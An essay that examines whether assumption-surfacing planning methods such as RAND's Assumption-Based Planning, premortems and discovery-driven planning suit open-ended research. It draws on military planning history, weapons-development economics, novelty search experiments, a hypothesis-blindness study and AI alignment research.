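# Whether assumption-surfacing methods built for operational plans suit open-ended research programs

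## What assumption-surfacing methods do and what they take for granted

Assumption-surfacing methods are procedures for writing down the premises a plan depends on and finding those that could fail. Armies, companies and intelligence agencies use them because planners often forget, or never notice, what they are taking for granted. The word "surfacing" appears in management research, where *Assumptional Analysis*, a paper in *Management Science*, set out a procedure for uncovering a policy's key assumptions and then challenging them.

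Scientists' plans also rest on assumptions, but it is less clear that the same methods suit them. Researchers may revise their goals as results come in, cannot list in advance everything they will do, and may study systems that nobody has built. Some people expect the methods to commit such research to a direction too early. Others think research needs the methods more than armies do, and there is also a case for choosing the method by the kind of uncertainty a project faces. Much of the disagreement depends on what the methods require of their users, which is easiest to see in Assumption-Based Planning (ABP) because it has detailed instructions.

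### The five steps of Assumption-Based Planning

RAND, an American nonprofit research institution, developed ABP for the US Army's long-range planning. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) set out the method in *Assumption-Based Planning* after four years of work on it. Until then, Army planners had extrapolated trends to a "most likely" future world and planned for that one. This is reasonable when that world has, say, at least an even chance of coming about, but after the Soviet Union collapsed, no single projection was that likely. ABP starts instead from what an organization already assumes, which planners can find out today. It needs an existing plan to work on, and Dewar, in a 2002 book also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, called it a "post-planning" tool.

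The method grew out of an exercise called Army 21, in which the Army considered how it might fight up to 30 years ahead. RAND's team examined the September 1990 draft of a concept for future doctrine, the AirLand Battle-Future Umbrella Concept. One premise they found, "Our long-range weapons will be militarily effective", illustrates how the method's five steps work.

The work begins with a list of important assumptions. Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as "an assertion about some characteristic of the future" that underlies an organization's current operations or plans. They deliberately left truth out of the definition, because people often mistake judgments for facts. Their example is the statement that the Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks, which sounds like a fact but rests on indirect measurement. (Dewar (2002), in *A taxonomy of assumptions*, later replaced "assertion" with "judgment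 or evaluation".) An assumption is important "if its negation would lead to significant changes" in the operations or plans. This is narrower than the everyday sense of the word. The Army had spent heavily on preparing to fight alongside other nations' forces, but the premise that it would do so was not important in this sense, because the Army would operate the same way without those forces. The premise that the long-range weapons would work was important, because the concept would be in serious trouble if they didn't. In the 2002 book Dewar renamed such premises "load-bearing", which is a better term because it suggests that the plan depends on them.

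The Army 21 team found its assumptions by reading the documents and interviewing the people at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, who had written them. Together they agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. To establish the implicit assumption about long-range weapons, for example, the team had to show where the concept relied on such weapons, how it would suffer without them, and that the documents did not discuss what to do in that case. The work on implicit assumptions seems to have been worthwhile, because Dewar and colleagues judged in retrospect that, of the nine sample assumptions they print, only the implicit ones were arguably important.

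In the second step, planners look for vulnerable assumptions. An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it false within the planning horizon, the furthest date planners consider. Without a horizon, every assumption would be vulnerable, since anything may change eventually. Planners collect "elements of change", which are events or conditions that differ from today, could plausibly occur before the horizon, and are relevant to the organization's plans. They aim to cover what could happen, though Dewar and colleagues say planners at this stage are always tempted to predict what will happen instead.

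To collect such changes, RAND's team ran a Delphi, a way of pooling expert opinion in rounds so that no one person dominates. Participants were asked to imagine waking after a 30-year sleep, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war, and having to guess the Army's missions and way of fighting. Before guessing, each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world. The team wanted the questions rather than the guesses, because an expert who asks whether projectile weapons still dominate the battlefield has named something that might change. Sixteen people began and 14 finished all three rounds. The group was narrow for this purpose, since all of them worked at RAND, nearly half as serving officers on assignment.

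The team then matched questions to assumptions. They had no systematic procedure for this and described it as a creative process. They carried four pairs forward.

| Assumption | Question pointing to a change that could break it |
|---|---|
| US long-range weapons will be effective | Have there been breakthroughs in weapons, propulsion and transport? |
| The US will have at least rough parity in surveillance, long-range weapons and mobility | Does any nation have forces that could threaten the US or its policy? |
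| The Army will keep a primary role in maintaining global stability | Is the US still the world's policeman? |
| The doctrine will cover most of what the Army does | Has the Army taken on more domestic missions? |

The next step is to identify signposts. Dewar and colleagues define a signpost as an event, or the crossing of a threshold, that "clearly indicates" that an assumption has become more or less likely to fail. Clarity is the difficult requirement, since the indication has to be unambiguous and preferably hard for an adversary to fake. The long-range weapons met it easily because countermeasures to precision guidance and stealth are visible when a rival demonstrates a technology, when the rival later fields it, and when other countries acquire it. The time between demonstration and fielding is fairly well known, so these signposts also give a rough timetable. A war in which the weapons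 plainly failed would be another signpost, but a late one.

The premise about global stability was much harder to monitor. It could fail if, for example, the United Nations took over as the world's policeman. But a single UN intervention would prove little, and Dewar and colleagues thought that even intervention in each of the next seven conflicts would leave room for doubt. Participants in an Army-sponsored workshop on these future worlds tried hard but could not name one incident that would clearly signal the change.

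The fourth step is to define shaping actions, which are steps the organization takes in the current planning cycle, "intended to control the vulnerability of an important assumption". Planners usually want to keep the assumption true, but they may try to make it fail if they come to prefer the alternative. For the long-range weapons, the main shaping action was to concentrate research and development on keeping them effective. This meant funding work on countermeasures to precision guidance and stealth, and on ways to defeat those countermeasures. Dewar and colleagues admit that this is somewhat obvious, but they think the exercise added a link between that part of the research budget and the soundness of the whole doctrine.

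Planners cannot do everything at once, so they time each action by the warning they expect. If a signpost will give warning early enough for an action to take effect, the action can wait for the signpost. If the warning will come too late, planners should consider acting now. If they expect no warning, the action can wait only if the organization could carry it out quickly after the assumption fails. For example, if an assumption looks safe for 25 years and preparing for its failure takes eight, preparation can wait 17 years. If the assumption looks safe for 20 years and preparation takes 20, preparation has to start today.

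The last step is to find hedging actions, which the organization takes in the current planning cycle to prepare for the failure of an important assumption. Dewar and colleagues give the example of a picnic, where the hosts cannot stop the rain but can clear a space indoors beforehand and put the barbecue under the eaves. Hedges take more work to find than shaping actions because planners have to suppose that the assumption has already failed and plan again from there. The recommended way is to write a fictitious but plausible world around the failure, decide how the organization would best respond, and pick out the parts of the response that have to start now.

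For the long-range weapons, that world is one in which rivals can counter precision and stealth, and the Army can no longer set up the conditions for a decisive engagement. Dewar and colleagues name no particular hedge for it, arguing only that some hedging should begin at once because such failures can come as a surprise, as anti-tank weapons did in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. Their example of a hedge with a known result is from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, as described by the strategist Peter Schwartz. Shell's planners had imagined a Soviet Union that opened up to the West and sold Europe cheap gas. The company could prepare for this without predicting it. It worked to reduce the cost of a planned offshore gas platform and declined to buy other oil companies at premium prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves at half the price of six months earlier.

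Each of these imagined worlds contains only one failed assumption because the number of possible combinations grows quickly. If planners have M vulnerable assumptions, each paired with one way of failing, there are 2^M − 1 worlds in which at least one assumption fails. That makes 15 worlds for the four Army 21 pairs, 1,023 for ten pairs, and more than eight million for 23. Dewar and colleagues therefore treat failures one at a time, which leaves M worlds, and make an exception only where someone can show that a particular combination needs special attention. As a result, planners may miss failures that tend to occur together. In Army 21, one breakthrough by a rival could have undermined both the premise that American long-range weapons would work and the premise of parity.

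It is hard to establish how much good the exercise did. Dewar wrote in 2002 that uncovering an implicit assumption about America's lead in long-range weapons had prompted changes to the doctrine, which then addressed the need to keep that lead. This is the developer's own account, and he dates the finding to 1987, three years before the documents used in the 1993 report. The strongest test of the method that Dewar and colleagues offered in 1993 was whether planners found it useful.

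### Discovery-driven planning, the premortem and the key assumptions check

Companies face a similar problem when they enter a business they do not yet understand. Business-school professors Rita McGrath and Ian MacMillan developed discovery-driven planning, in which managers start from the result that would make a venture worthwhile and work back to what must be true for it to happen. *Using Real Options Discipline for Highly Uncertain Technology Investments* (MacMillan, van Putten and colleagues, 2006) illustrates the method with BioBarrier, a simplified example of a firm selling an infection-preventing wash to hospitals. The firm wants $10 million in operating profit and a 20 percent return on sales, so it must sell $50 million worth of the wash and spend no more than $40 million. At $50 a gallon, that means selling a million gallons a year, which requires four production plants. The planners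 continue this reasoning down to the delivery charges. When they add up the costs, before anyone has built anything, the total is about half a million dollars over the limit.

Each uncertain figure in such a plan has a range as well as a best guess. Planners simulate the business many times, varying all the assumptions at random within their ranges, to see which ones affect the result most. In the BioBarrier case, four variables explain about 90 percent of the variation in profit. The team tests the critical assumptions at checkpoints before major investments, and at each checkpoint it either plans again with what it has learned or shuts the project down.

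MacMillan and colleagues put a value on being able to stop a project. Suppose a technology costs 25 to develop and 200 to scale up, with a 5 percent chance of working and a return of 4,000 if it does. A firm that commits to the whole budget at the start can expect to lose 25 (−225 + 0.05 × 4,000 = −25), while a firm that spends the 200 only if the technology works can expect to gain 165 (−25 + 0.05 × (4,000 − 200) = 165).

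MacMillan told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online publication, that companies should "know from the start that the plan is wrong". But McGrath has planners start from a target. They first define what success would look like, perhaps three to five years out, and derive the rest of the plan from it. Success may mean profit, social impact or a change in people's behavior, but the planners have to choose something.

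The premortem, developed by the psychologist Gary Klein, is far quicker. The National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a training sheet drawn from Klein's 2003 book *The Power of Intuition*, describes the procedure. A team that already knows the plan meets for about an hour. The leader announces that a crystal ball has shown the plan ending in complete and embarrassing failure, but not why. Each member spends three minutes writing down every possible reason for the failure, and then the members take turns reading out one reason at a time until their lists run out. The team addresses the two or three most worrying items first, schedules another meeting for the rest, and reviews the list every three or four months.

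Klein argues that people who worry about a plan in the ordinary way still assume, without noticing, that it will work, and that starting from its failure removes this assumption. McDermott (2023), who took part in a premortem as a new graduate at Klein's company, no longer remembers the project but remembers that the exercise got everyone talking. That is useful when junior people are in the room, but it takes trials to show whether a premortem turns up better reasons a plan might fail than ordinary criticism does.

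Intelligence analysts apply the same idea to judgments about the world. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce describe the key assumptions check as a systematic effort to identify and question the assumptions behind an analyst's reading of the evidence. The procedure comes from the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a manual of such techniques. As the web page *Key Assumptions Check* outlines it, analysts write down their current conclusion for all to see, list every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for it to hold, and challenge each one. The check is most useful at the start of a project, but it also helps when a group has worked on a question for so long that its view has become fixed. American agencies took up structured techniques more widely after their failures over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction,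 but Artner and colleagues found that the agencies did little to test whether the techniques improve analysis.

### Operational plans and open-ended research

An open-ended research program is a sustained line of research whose members expect to revise its goals based on what they find. The Army's draft doctrine, by contrast, served a mission the Army already had, described how the Army would fight, and existed in a fixed version that RAND's team could analyze while its writers were available to answer questions.

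Suppose instead that a research group sets out to measure how honestly an AI system reports its own reasoning. After a year, the group may decide that "honestly" covered two separate properties, that one of them is not worth measuring, and that the other requires experiments they could not have described at the start. The plan would not have failed, because the group would have learned what it should have been asking.

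Dewar and colleagues distinguish means-uncertain planning, where the goal is clear but the route is not, from ends-uncertain planning, where the goal itself is unclear. An army planning for next month is doing the first, and an army planning for 2050 is doing the second. Open-ended research is ends-uncertain from the start. The Army's goals became unclear because the world around it changed. A research group's goals change largely because of its own results, so the better the work goes, the sooner the original plan may be out of date.

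The charge against taking assumption-surfacing methods into research is that they presume fixed goals, known actions and observable signposts.

ABP relies on goals from its first step. Planners decide whether an assumption is load-bearing by asking whether the plan would change without it, and the answer means little if the plan is about to change anyway. BioBarrier's whole list of assumptions depends on a profit figure, and a premortem team has to know what would count as a fiasco. On this argument, researchers who expect to replace their goal will end up with a careful list of assumptions for a project they are no longer doing. ABP's designers, however, recommended the method above all for planning in which the ends are uncertain.

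These methods take for granted that planners know what actions they will take. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to look for assumptions behind statements of what the organization will do, especially statements that express a choice, such as an intention to stress offensive operations. A discovery-driven plan is detailed enough to include the number of sales calls. Researchers can seldom say what they will be doing three experiments from now, because each experiment depends on the one before, and they can't list the assumptions behind actions they haven't thought of yet. The Army's Force XXI plan posed a milder form of this problem because it was still incomplete. When RAND applied assumption-based planning to it, Leed, Isaacson and Dewar (1997) had to add a step to connect the plan's assumptions with the actions it recommended.

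Signposts require planners to know in advance what a warning would look like. The Army could watch for countermeasures to its long-range weapons because precision guidance and stealth already existed, and because it knew roughly how long a new weapon takes to get from demonstration to the field. Researchers studying a system that nobody has built have no such record, and may not know which measurement would matter. The Army's planners did not always have such a record either. They could describe a world policed by the United Nations in some detail but could not name the event that would show it had arrived.

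## The case that these methods make research rigid too early

Most people who make this case come from organization theory, the economics of weapons development, computer science and biology, and they object to fixed goals, early specifications, measures of progress and hypotheses. They were not writing about ABP or the premortem, and not all of their arguments apply to assumption-surfacing methods. A team that uses such a method writes down what its plan takes for granted, and often it also commits to a goal with milestones. It can do the first without the second, so an argument against milestones may not apply to writing down assumptions.

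### Goals that people discover by acting

The organization theorist James March made the most basic objection in his 1971 essay "The Technology of Foolishness". NYU Stern's course summary of his argument, also titled *The Technology of Foolishness*, lists three beliefs about good decisions that he thought modern societies took on faith: that purposes exist before action, that people should act consistently with their beliefs and roles, and that they should decide by projecting the effects of each option rather than by intuition or tradition. March mainly disputed the first, arguing that people often learn what they want by doing something and finding out whether they value it.

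In March's account, a choice involves two guesses, one about what an action will lead to and one about what the chooser will want by then. *Entrepreneurial logics for a technology of foolishness* (2005), which applies his idea to expert entrepreneurs, describes the usual tools of decision-making as attempts to improve the first guess. ABP is mostly such a tool. Two of the four premises that RAND's team carried forward in Army 21 concerned the Army's own missions, but the changes that might invalidate them came from outside the Army. None of ABP's five steps involves looking for ways the planners' own work might change what they want.

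This happens often in research. *A hypothesis is a liability* (Yanai and Lercher, 2020) describes a project in which a graduate student, Michal Levin, led the collection of gene-expression data from the embryos of five worm species. The group hoped to learn how the genes regulate one another. Instead, they found a distinctive stage of development, which they took to be the one at which embryos of different worm species are most alike. If the group had held strictly to its original purpose, it might have dismissed the dataset.

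March's remedy was playfulness, meaning that people deliberately and temporarily relax the usual rules so they can try things they cannot yet justify. He wanted this to supplement ordinary reasoning, not replace it. *March and the pursuit of organizational intelligence* (2020), a review of his career, interprets all his work as saying that organizations need both rational procedure and "sensible foolishness" because goals are unstable and inconsistent. March's essay argues from everyday experience and gives no rule for how long a group should play before it asks what it has learned.

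One of March's suggestions was to treat goals as hypotheses, and a group has to state a hypothesis before it can doubt it. A research team that writes "we are assuming that honesty is one property and that it is worth measuring" is doing roughly what he recommended. His argument is a much stronger objection to discovery-driven planning, which cannot begin until the planners have chosen a target. It is also an objection to requiring a list of assumptions before work can start. Someone acting playfully by definition cannot yet say what must be true for the action to prove worthwhile, and a funder who insists on an answer will get either an invented one or a safer project.

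### What RAND's economists found in weapons development

RAND published warnings against early specification 35 years before it published ABP. In *Application of Operations Research to Development Decisions* (1958), Burton Klein and William Meckling, RAND economists who had been studying how the United States developed new weapons, argued that spending a development budget well is a very different problem from running an existing operation well. They thought the developer should begin with work that could lead to many finished products and narrow the choice along the way, rather than choose among those products at the start. A companion report, Klein, Meckling and Mesthene's *Military Research and Development Policies* (1958), drew on case histories of aircraft, engines and bombing-navigation systems that the military had developed since the war.

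Klein (1962) reports in *The Decision Making Problem in Development* that, of six recent fighter projects, four ended up with a different engine from the one planned and three with different electronics. Five needed extensive changes to the airframe before they flew satisfactorily, and three ended up in a different operational role. Only one plane had both the technology and the role its planners intended, and even that one was going to matter less than they had hoped, partly because a fighter begun for another purpose could already do the job about as well. Engines were especially hard to predict. Of 24 weapon projects started since the Second World War, only three kept their first choice of engine, and nine had three or more engines associated with them at one time or another.

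Klein contrasted developing a fighter, where engineers have to find out what their options are, with building a bridge, where they mostly make the best use of what they already know. The surprises did not depend on new science. Most of the radars he looked at used principles engineers had understood since the war, yet in all but two of a dozen programs, the spending after the first full-scale test was several times the spending before it.

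Uncertainty of this kind favors loose plans over tight ones only when a developer can resolve much of it early. Klein reasoned that a developer who must spend the whole $100 million to learn what a system will cost may as well trust the first estimate and choose the option with the lowest expected cost. A loose plan makes more sense if $15 or $20 million buys most of the information. Suppose that device A will certainly cost 100 and that device B will cost either 60 or 160, with equal chances. B's expected cost is 110, so a planner who has to commit today picks A. But if the first 15 spent on B reveals its full cost, the planner can start with B, finish it if the total will be 60, and otherwise switch to A for a total of 115. Starting with B then has an expected cost of 87.5, which is less than the cost of A, even though B looked more expensive at first.

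Klein had some data on whether developers can learn this early. For eight missile programs, he had 35 estimates, made at different stages, of when the missile would be ready. He measured each error as a share of the time remaining, so being five years off with ten to go counted the same as being one year off with two to go. The estimates improved fairly continuously in seven of the programs, but in the eighth they got worse after development began. In preliminary results on costs, from 71 estimates for 22 aircraft and missile systems, nine of 12 comparisons fitted the expectation that errors shrink as work proceeds and are larger for more ambitious projects.

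Klein's conclusion about specifications went further than this evidence. He wrote that in almost all the outstanding programs, the developer began with "a very loose definition of the system", tested rudimentary hardware early and tried several approaches to the hard problems. He thought a developer who insisted on one exact combination of thrust and fuel economy would probably get it eventually, but could have had a better engine for the same effort. He admitted that he could not prove this to a skeptic. His group had about 50 military case studies and a few civilian ones, and judged for itself which programs were outstanding. It had begun its study of private firms with the successful ones because they were more willing to cooperate. The case studies are good evidence that detailed plans seldom survived, but weaker evidence that loose definitions caused the outstanding programs to succeed.

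Project managers, however, now largely favor a phased model that starts with a clear mission and system. Lenfle and Loch (2010) point out in *Lost Roots* that the projects of the 1940s and 1950s that supposedly founded the discipline began instead with missions beyond what was then possible, and let solutions emerge, partly through parallel trials. Brady, Davies and Nightingale (2012), in *Dealing with uncertainty in complex projects*, find Klein and Meckling's article still relevant to such projects, though it was long overlooked.

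In 1962 the economist Albert Hirschman and the political scientist Charles Lindblom compared Klein and Meckling's work with Hirschman's own on poor countries' economies and Lindblom's on government policy. They found the same advice in all three fields, that it is unwise to specify objectives in much detail when hardly anyone knows how to reach them, and sensible to revise goals as one learns what is achievable.

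So far, this evidence supports naming assumptions. In almost every one of Klein's fighter projects, "the plane will use this engine" was a load-bearing assumption. A team that had marked it as vulnerable in the first month would have had a reason to keep the airframe adaptable. Klein's advice to test rudimentary hardware early also resembles the checkpoints in discovery-driven planning.

Another of Hirschman and Lindblom's objections does apply to naming assumptions. They thought that trying to foresee every difficulty can leave people worse at responding to the ones that arise, and that a mistaken diagnosis made in advance can complicate a problem that people would have solved more easily by running into it. A long list of assumptions could have this effect by reassuring a team that it has found everything. The objection matters more for larger exercises. They were writing about comprehensive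 planning, and it would be odd to apply it to a one-hour premortem.

### Stepping stones that do not resemble the goal

Klein's developers at least knew roughly what they wanted. A more radical argument is that even a correct goal can mislead people, because the steps toward it may look like steps away from it. The best-known evidence comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program develops solutions by copying and varying the best ones so far. Normally the program picks the best with a fitness function, a score for how close each candidate comes to the objective. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tried selecting candidates without using the objective.

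They call this difficulty deception. A problem is deceptive when following the score does not lead to the solution in a reasonable time. Their everyday example is the Chinese finger trap. Anyone caught in one wants to pull their fingers apart, which tightens the trap, but has to push them together to get out. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious an objective is, the less the score reveals about which way to go.

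Novelty search, their alternative, rewards each candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones. The experimenter first decides how to describe a behavior. The program then compares each new candidate with its k nearest neighbors, the k most similar behaviors in the current population and in an archive of past behaviors that were unusual when they first appeared. The candidate's score is its average distance from them:

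ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

Here x is the new behavior and μ₁ to μₖ are its neighbors. A candidate scores higher the farther it is from its neighbors. If the score passes a threshold, the behavior enters the archive, so later candidates get little credit for repeating it. The highest-scoring candidates reproduce. The program checks whether any candidate has reached the objective only to determine when to stop.

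Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, using six sensors that detected nearby walls and four that showed the direction of the goal. One version of the program rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, measured by straight-line distance. The novelty version rewarded them for finishing where few had finished before, and a third selected robots at random. All three bred the networks in the same way. In the hard maze, dead ends ran close to the goal, and the real route first led well away from it.

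| Maze | Runs solved when rewarding closeness | Runs solved when rewarding novelty | Runs solved with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

In the hard maze, rewarding robots for getting closer to the goal worked no better than choosing among them at random. (The paper reports three successes for closeness there in one place and four in another.) Even in the medium maze, where both methods always succeeded, rewarding closeness took about 56,000 trials on average, compared with about 18,000 for rewarding novelty.

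The result in the last row limits how far these findings apply. With two walls gone, a robot could always end up somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside, without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search needed an environment that limited the number of ways to be different, and Lehman and Stanley themselves say it is no panacea. An open-ended research field is probably more like the maze without the walls, since there is always another measurement nobody has made. The successful novelty search runs in the hard maze also took about 35,000 trials each on average, which is easy in simulation but far more than the number of projects any laboratory will ever run.

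Even after giving up the objective, the experimenters had to assume which differences between robots mattered. Novelty search worked when they guessed well and compared robots by finishing position. When they compared robots by distance from the goal instead, two robots at opposite ends of the maze could count as identical, and novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

The closeness version also failed because of an assumption that someone could have written down. Straight-line distance is a good measure of progress only if no walls are in the way, and the designers had deliberately put walls there. Programs can sometimes solve deceptive problems by splitting one objective into several and selecting on each separately, which suggests that the problem is often a crude measure rather than having an objective at all. For a research group, the maze is a strong argument against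 a milestone such as "the score on this benchmark must rise every quarter", but it also supports asking what assumptions are behind that milestone.

More recent open-ended systems keep the archive but go back to scoring results. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, released in 2025, has language models propose changes to a computer program and keeps a varied collection of earlier versions to build on, but the user must supply code that grades every result automatically. The Darwin Gödel Machine, described the same year by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It keeps old versions of itself, including weaker ones, and can branch off from any of them. On a standard set of software-repair tasks, its success rate rose from 20 to 50 percent, and it did worse when the researchers made it build only on its latest version. Some ancestors of the best agent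 had scored lower than their own parents, which supports the stepping-stone part of Lehman and Stanley's argument. But the benchmark stayed the same throughout. In the terms ABP's designers used, these systems are means-uncertain. They search freely for a route to a goal that people have fixed, and they offer little guidance to a group that does not know what it should score.

### What a stated hypothesis hides

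A group that gives up milestones may still approach its data with a definite question, and Yanai and Lercher argue that the question has a hidden drawback. They distinguish "day science", in which researchers test ideas, from "night science", in which they come up with them. In their view, a hypothesis helps with testing but also keeps people from looking at the rest of the data.

To test this, Yanai and Lercher adapted a famous psychology experiment in which people watch a video of students passing a basketball and count the passes. About half of the viewers fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit who walks into the middle of the scene and beats their chest. Yanai and Lercher made up a dataset of body mass indexes and step counts for one day for 1,786 people, with men and women in separate files. They asked one group of students to consider three hypotheses: that men and women differed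 in their average number of steps, that steps and body mass index were negatively correlated in women, and that the two were positively correlated in men. These students could also report anything else they concluded. The other group got no hypotheses and was asked only what it concluded from the data.

Anyone who plotted steps against body mass index saw a picture of a gorilla waving. Students without hypotheses were more likely to find it, with an odds ratio of 4.8 (P = 0.034, 33 students). Yanai and Lercher describe this as almost five times more likely, which overstates the difference because an odds ratio above 1 is larger than the matching ratio of probabilities. The reported figures fit a result in which 9 of 14 students without hypotheses and 5 of 19 with hypotheses found the gorilla, which would make the first group only about 2.4 times as likely to find it. With 33 students, the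 true effect could be much smaller or larger. Students with hypotheses also seemed more likely to give up early or not try at all, but that difference could easily have been due to chance (P = 0.21, 44 students).

The first group had to complete three set tasks before it could explore, so it may have run out of time or interest rather than been blinded by an idea. The students also hadn't formed the hypotheses themselves or cared about them. Someone who has spent years on a theory might be much more attached to it, or might know the data far better and plot everything routinely.

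In *The data-hypothesis relationship*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) argued that nobody can look at data without a hypothesis, because every choice of what to measure or plot already contains some expectation about what might matter. They also thought the gorilla was a poor stand-in for a discovery, because everybody recognizes a gorilla, whereas a scientific finding usually means nothing to people who lack the right question. Physicists found gravitational waves in 2015 because they had used a theory to work out what to build and what signal to look for.

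Felin and colleagues cite a study in which 83 percent of radiologists searching lung scans for nodules missed an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of a nodule. They take this to show that what people notice depends on what they have been asked to find. Yanai and Lercher could draw the same conclusion from their own experiment. Both sides think that a question directs attention, but they disagree about whether anyone can look without one. Yanai and Lercher replied that science is a long conversation in which each project's hypotheses come out of earlier data. In *Data bias* (2021), Felin and colleagues maintained that data are inert until someone comes to them with a problem to solve.

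The experiment gives some reason to worry about assumption lists as well as hypotheses. A team that has agreed on five premises and a signpost for each has decided where to look, and may miss what turns up elsewhere. Participants in RAND's Delphi partly avoided this by asking about the future world in general.

But the students who missed the gorilla had also missed an assumption. *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, observes that the shape of the data made any correlational analysis invalid. A correlation coefficient summarizes how closely points follow a straight line, and these points followed the outline of a gorilla. Students who had checked the assumptions behind a correlation would have had to plot the data, and would have found the gorilla while testing their hypotheses. Yanai and Lercher did not include a third group told to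 write down the assumptions behind each test before running it. Such a group would have shown whether naming assumptions narrows or widens people's attention.

Their later work suggests which result they might expect. *What puzzle are you in?* (Yanai and Lercher, 2022) sorts research problems into four kinds. One kind usually requires people to drop a constraint they had added without noticing, and some of the most surprising discoveries come from solving such problems. The paper's example is CRISPR, a pattern of short repeated sequences in the DNA of bacteria and related microbes, separated by equally short spacers. By 2000 biologists knew that the pattern was widespread, but nobody could work out what it was for. They had concentrated on the repeats and dismissed the spacers as unimportant. The spacers turned out to match the DNA of viruses and other threats, and the microbes use them to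 recognize attackers. "The spacers do not matter" was an implicit, load-bearing assumption of the kind ABP looks for.

Felin and colleagues make a similar point about evolution and relativity, which began when someone questioned a premise that everyone else took for granted, such as that species never change. So the two sides agree that finding hidden assumptions is valuable, though neither explains how a group could have found these on purpose. Yanai and Lercher add that researchers in the middle of a project cannot be sure which kind of puzzle they have. That is a reason to revisit the question several times and to distrust a list of assumptions drawn up once at the start.

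### Productive mistakes in AI alignment

Adam Shimi made a version of this case in his 2022 essay "Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers", about AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. He would not have bet on any of the alignment proposals then available, but he still thought the field was making progress, because research seldom advances through one clearly correct insight. More often, people build on ideas that look unpromising or learn something about the structure of the problem from a failed attempt, so a wrong proposal can still be well worth having.

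Shimi's argument resembles Lehman and Stanley's, but its stepping stones are wrong ideas, and it applies to far fewer attempts than their robots needed. Its obvious weakness is that people can usually tell which mistakes were productive only afterwards, so it could excuse almost any line of work in progress. Philosophers of science such as Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos had faced the same problem when they argued for protecting young research programs from early refutation.

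Naming assumptions may help make a mistake useful. Suppose someone proposes to supervise a powerful AI system by having a weaker one check its work, and the proposal fails because the weaker system can't recognize a bad argument. If the proposer wrote down that the scheme depended on this ability, other researchers can use that lesson in the next proposal. Otherwise, they may know only that the scheme did not work.

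The danger is that a reader may reject a proposal because the list shows a doubtful assumption. In the field as Shimi described it, every proposal rested on at least one, so a funder who rejected proposals for that reason would have had nothing to fund.

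## The case that research needs these methods most

If every proposal in a field rests on a doubtful assumption, researchers have good reason to identify that assumption before they spend years on the proposal. People who think research needs assumption-surfacing methods more than armies and companies do mostly point to how slowly research corrects its mistakes.

People running an operation built on a bad premise usually find out soon. If hospitals will not pay $50 a gallon for BioBarrier's wash, the company will see that in its first orders. A research group may not test its most doubtful premise until the end of a project, because the test needs everything else to be in place. In *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt describes how he used to cause this delay himself by doing the easy parts of a project first. He would then reach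 the hard part and find an obstacle that forced him to throw out the whole plan. For example, he might spend a while checking that an algorithm had the right statistical properties, then realize it was not flexible enough for realistic use.

The feedback that does arrive is often hard to interpret. When an experiment fails, the idea may be wrong, or the group may have executed a good idea badly. Steinhardt thinks researchers are too quick to say that an approach does not work after trying perhaps 0.1 percent of the ways of doing it. He has also made the opposite mistake, spending months on different approaches to a problem before noticing that they were all failing for the same reason, although he had enough data to see this a couple of weeks in.

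Colleagues may miss the error because they often share the premise. When biologists were dismissing CRISPR's spacers as unimportant, asking another CRISPR researcher would probably not have helped. An army has an enemy who gains by finding its false premises. Reviewers and rival labs partly fill that role for scientists, but most of them trained in the same field.

This case depends on slow feedback, which is common in research but also occurs elsewhere. RAND designed ABP for Army plans that reached up to 30 years ahead, and those planners could wait as long for an answer as any scientist. Some researchers get answers within hours. The case is strongest for projects that take years and in which the hardest test comes last.

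### Listing a project's assumptions and when it will test them

Michael Fischbach, a bioengineer at Stanford, and his mentor, the late Christopher Walsh, developed a framework and a course for choosing research problems. Fischbach described the framework in "Problem choice and decision trees in science and engineering", published in the journal *Cell* in 2024. Researchers who use the framework list the assumptions a project makes, judge how risky each one is, and write down when the project will test it. They then look for early go/no-go experiments, whose results decide whether the project should continue.

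Suppose a lab plans to engineer a gut bacterium that removes a compound doctors suspect of worsening kidney disease. Its list might look like this:

| Assumption | Risk | Test in the original plan | Possible earlier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab can give the bacterium the genes it needs | Low | Month 6 | None needed |
| The bacterium can survive among the microbes already in the gut | High | Month 24 | Feed mice an unmodified strain in month 2 |
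| Removing the compound slows the disease | High | Month 40 | Lower it in sick mice with an existing drug in month 4 |

Under the original plan, the lab would work for more than three years before learning whether the compound mattered. The drug experiment might not settle the question, because a drug can have other effects, but a clear failure in month 4 would save most of that time.

Such a list covers much the same ground as ABP's first two steps. After that, the lab has an advantage over the Army because researchers can often produce the evidence themselves, whereas RAND's planners could only watch for a rival to demonstrate a countermeasure to long-range weapons. This is a better reason to use the methods in research than the slowness of feedback, because a group can do something about an assumption as soon as it finds it.

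Drug developers already work in a similar way. *Risk in CNS drug discovery*, a paper on treatments for Alzheimer's disease, recommends that planners first settle which questions they must answer before each go/no-go decision, then design studies to answer them. Working backward from the decision avoids studies that would not affect it. This approach also suits a company that knows what kind of product it wants, a condition that open-ended research often does not meet.

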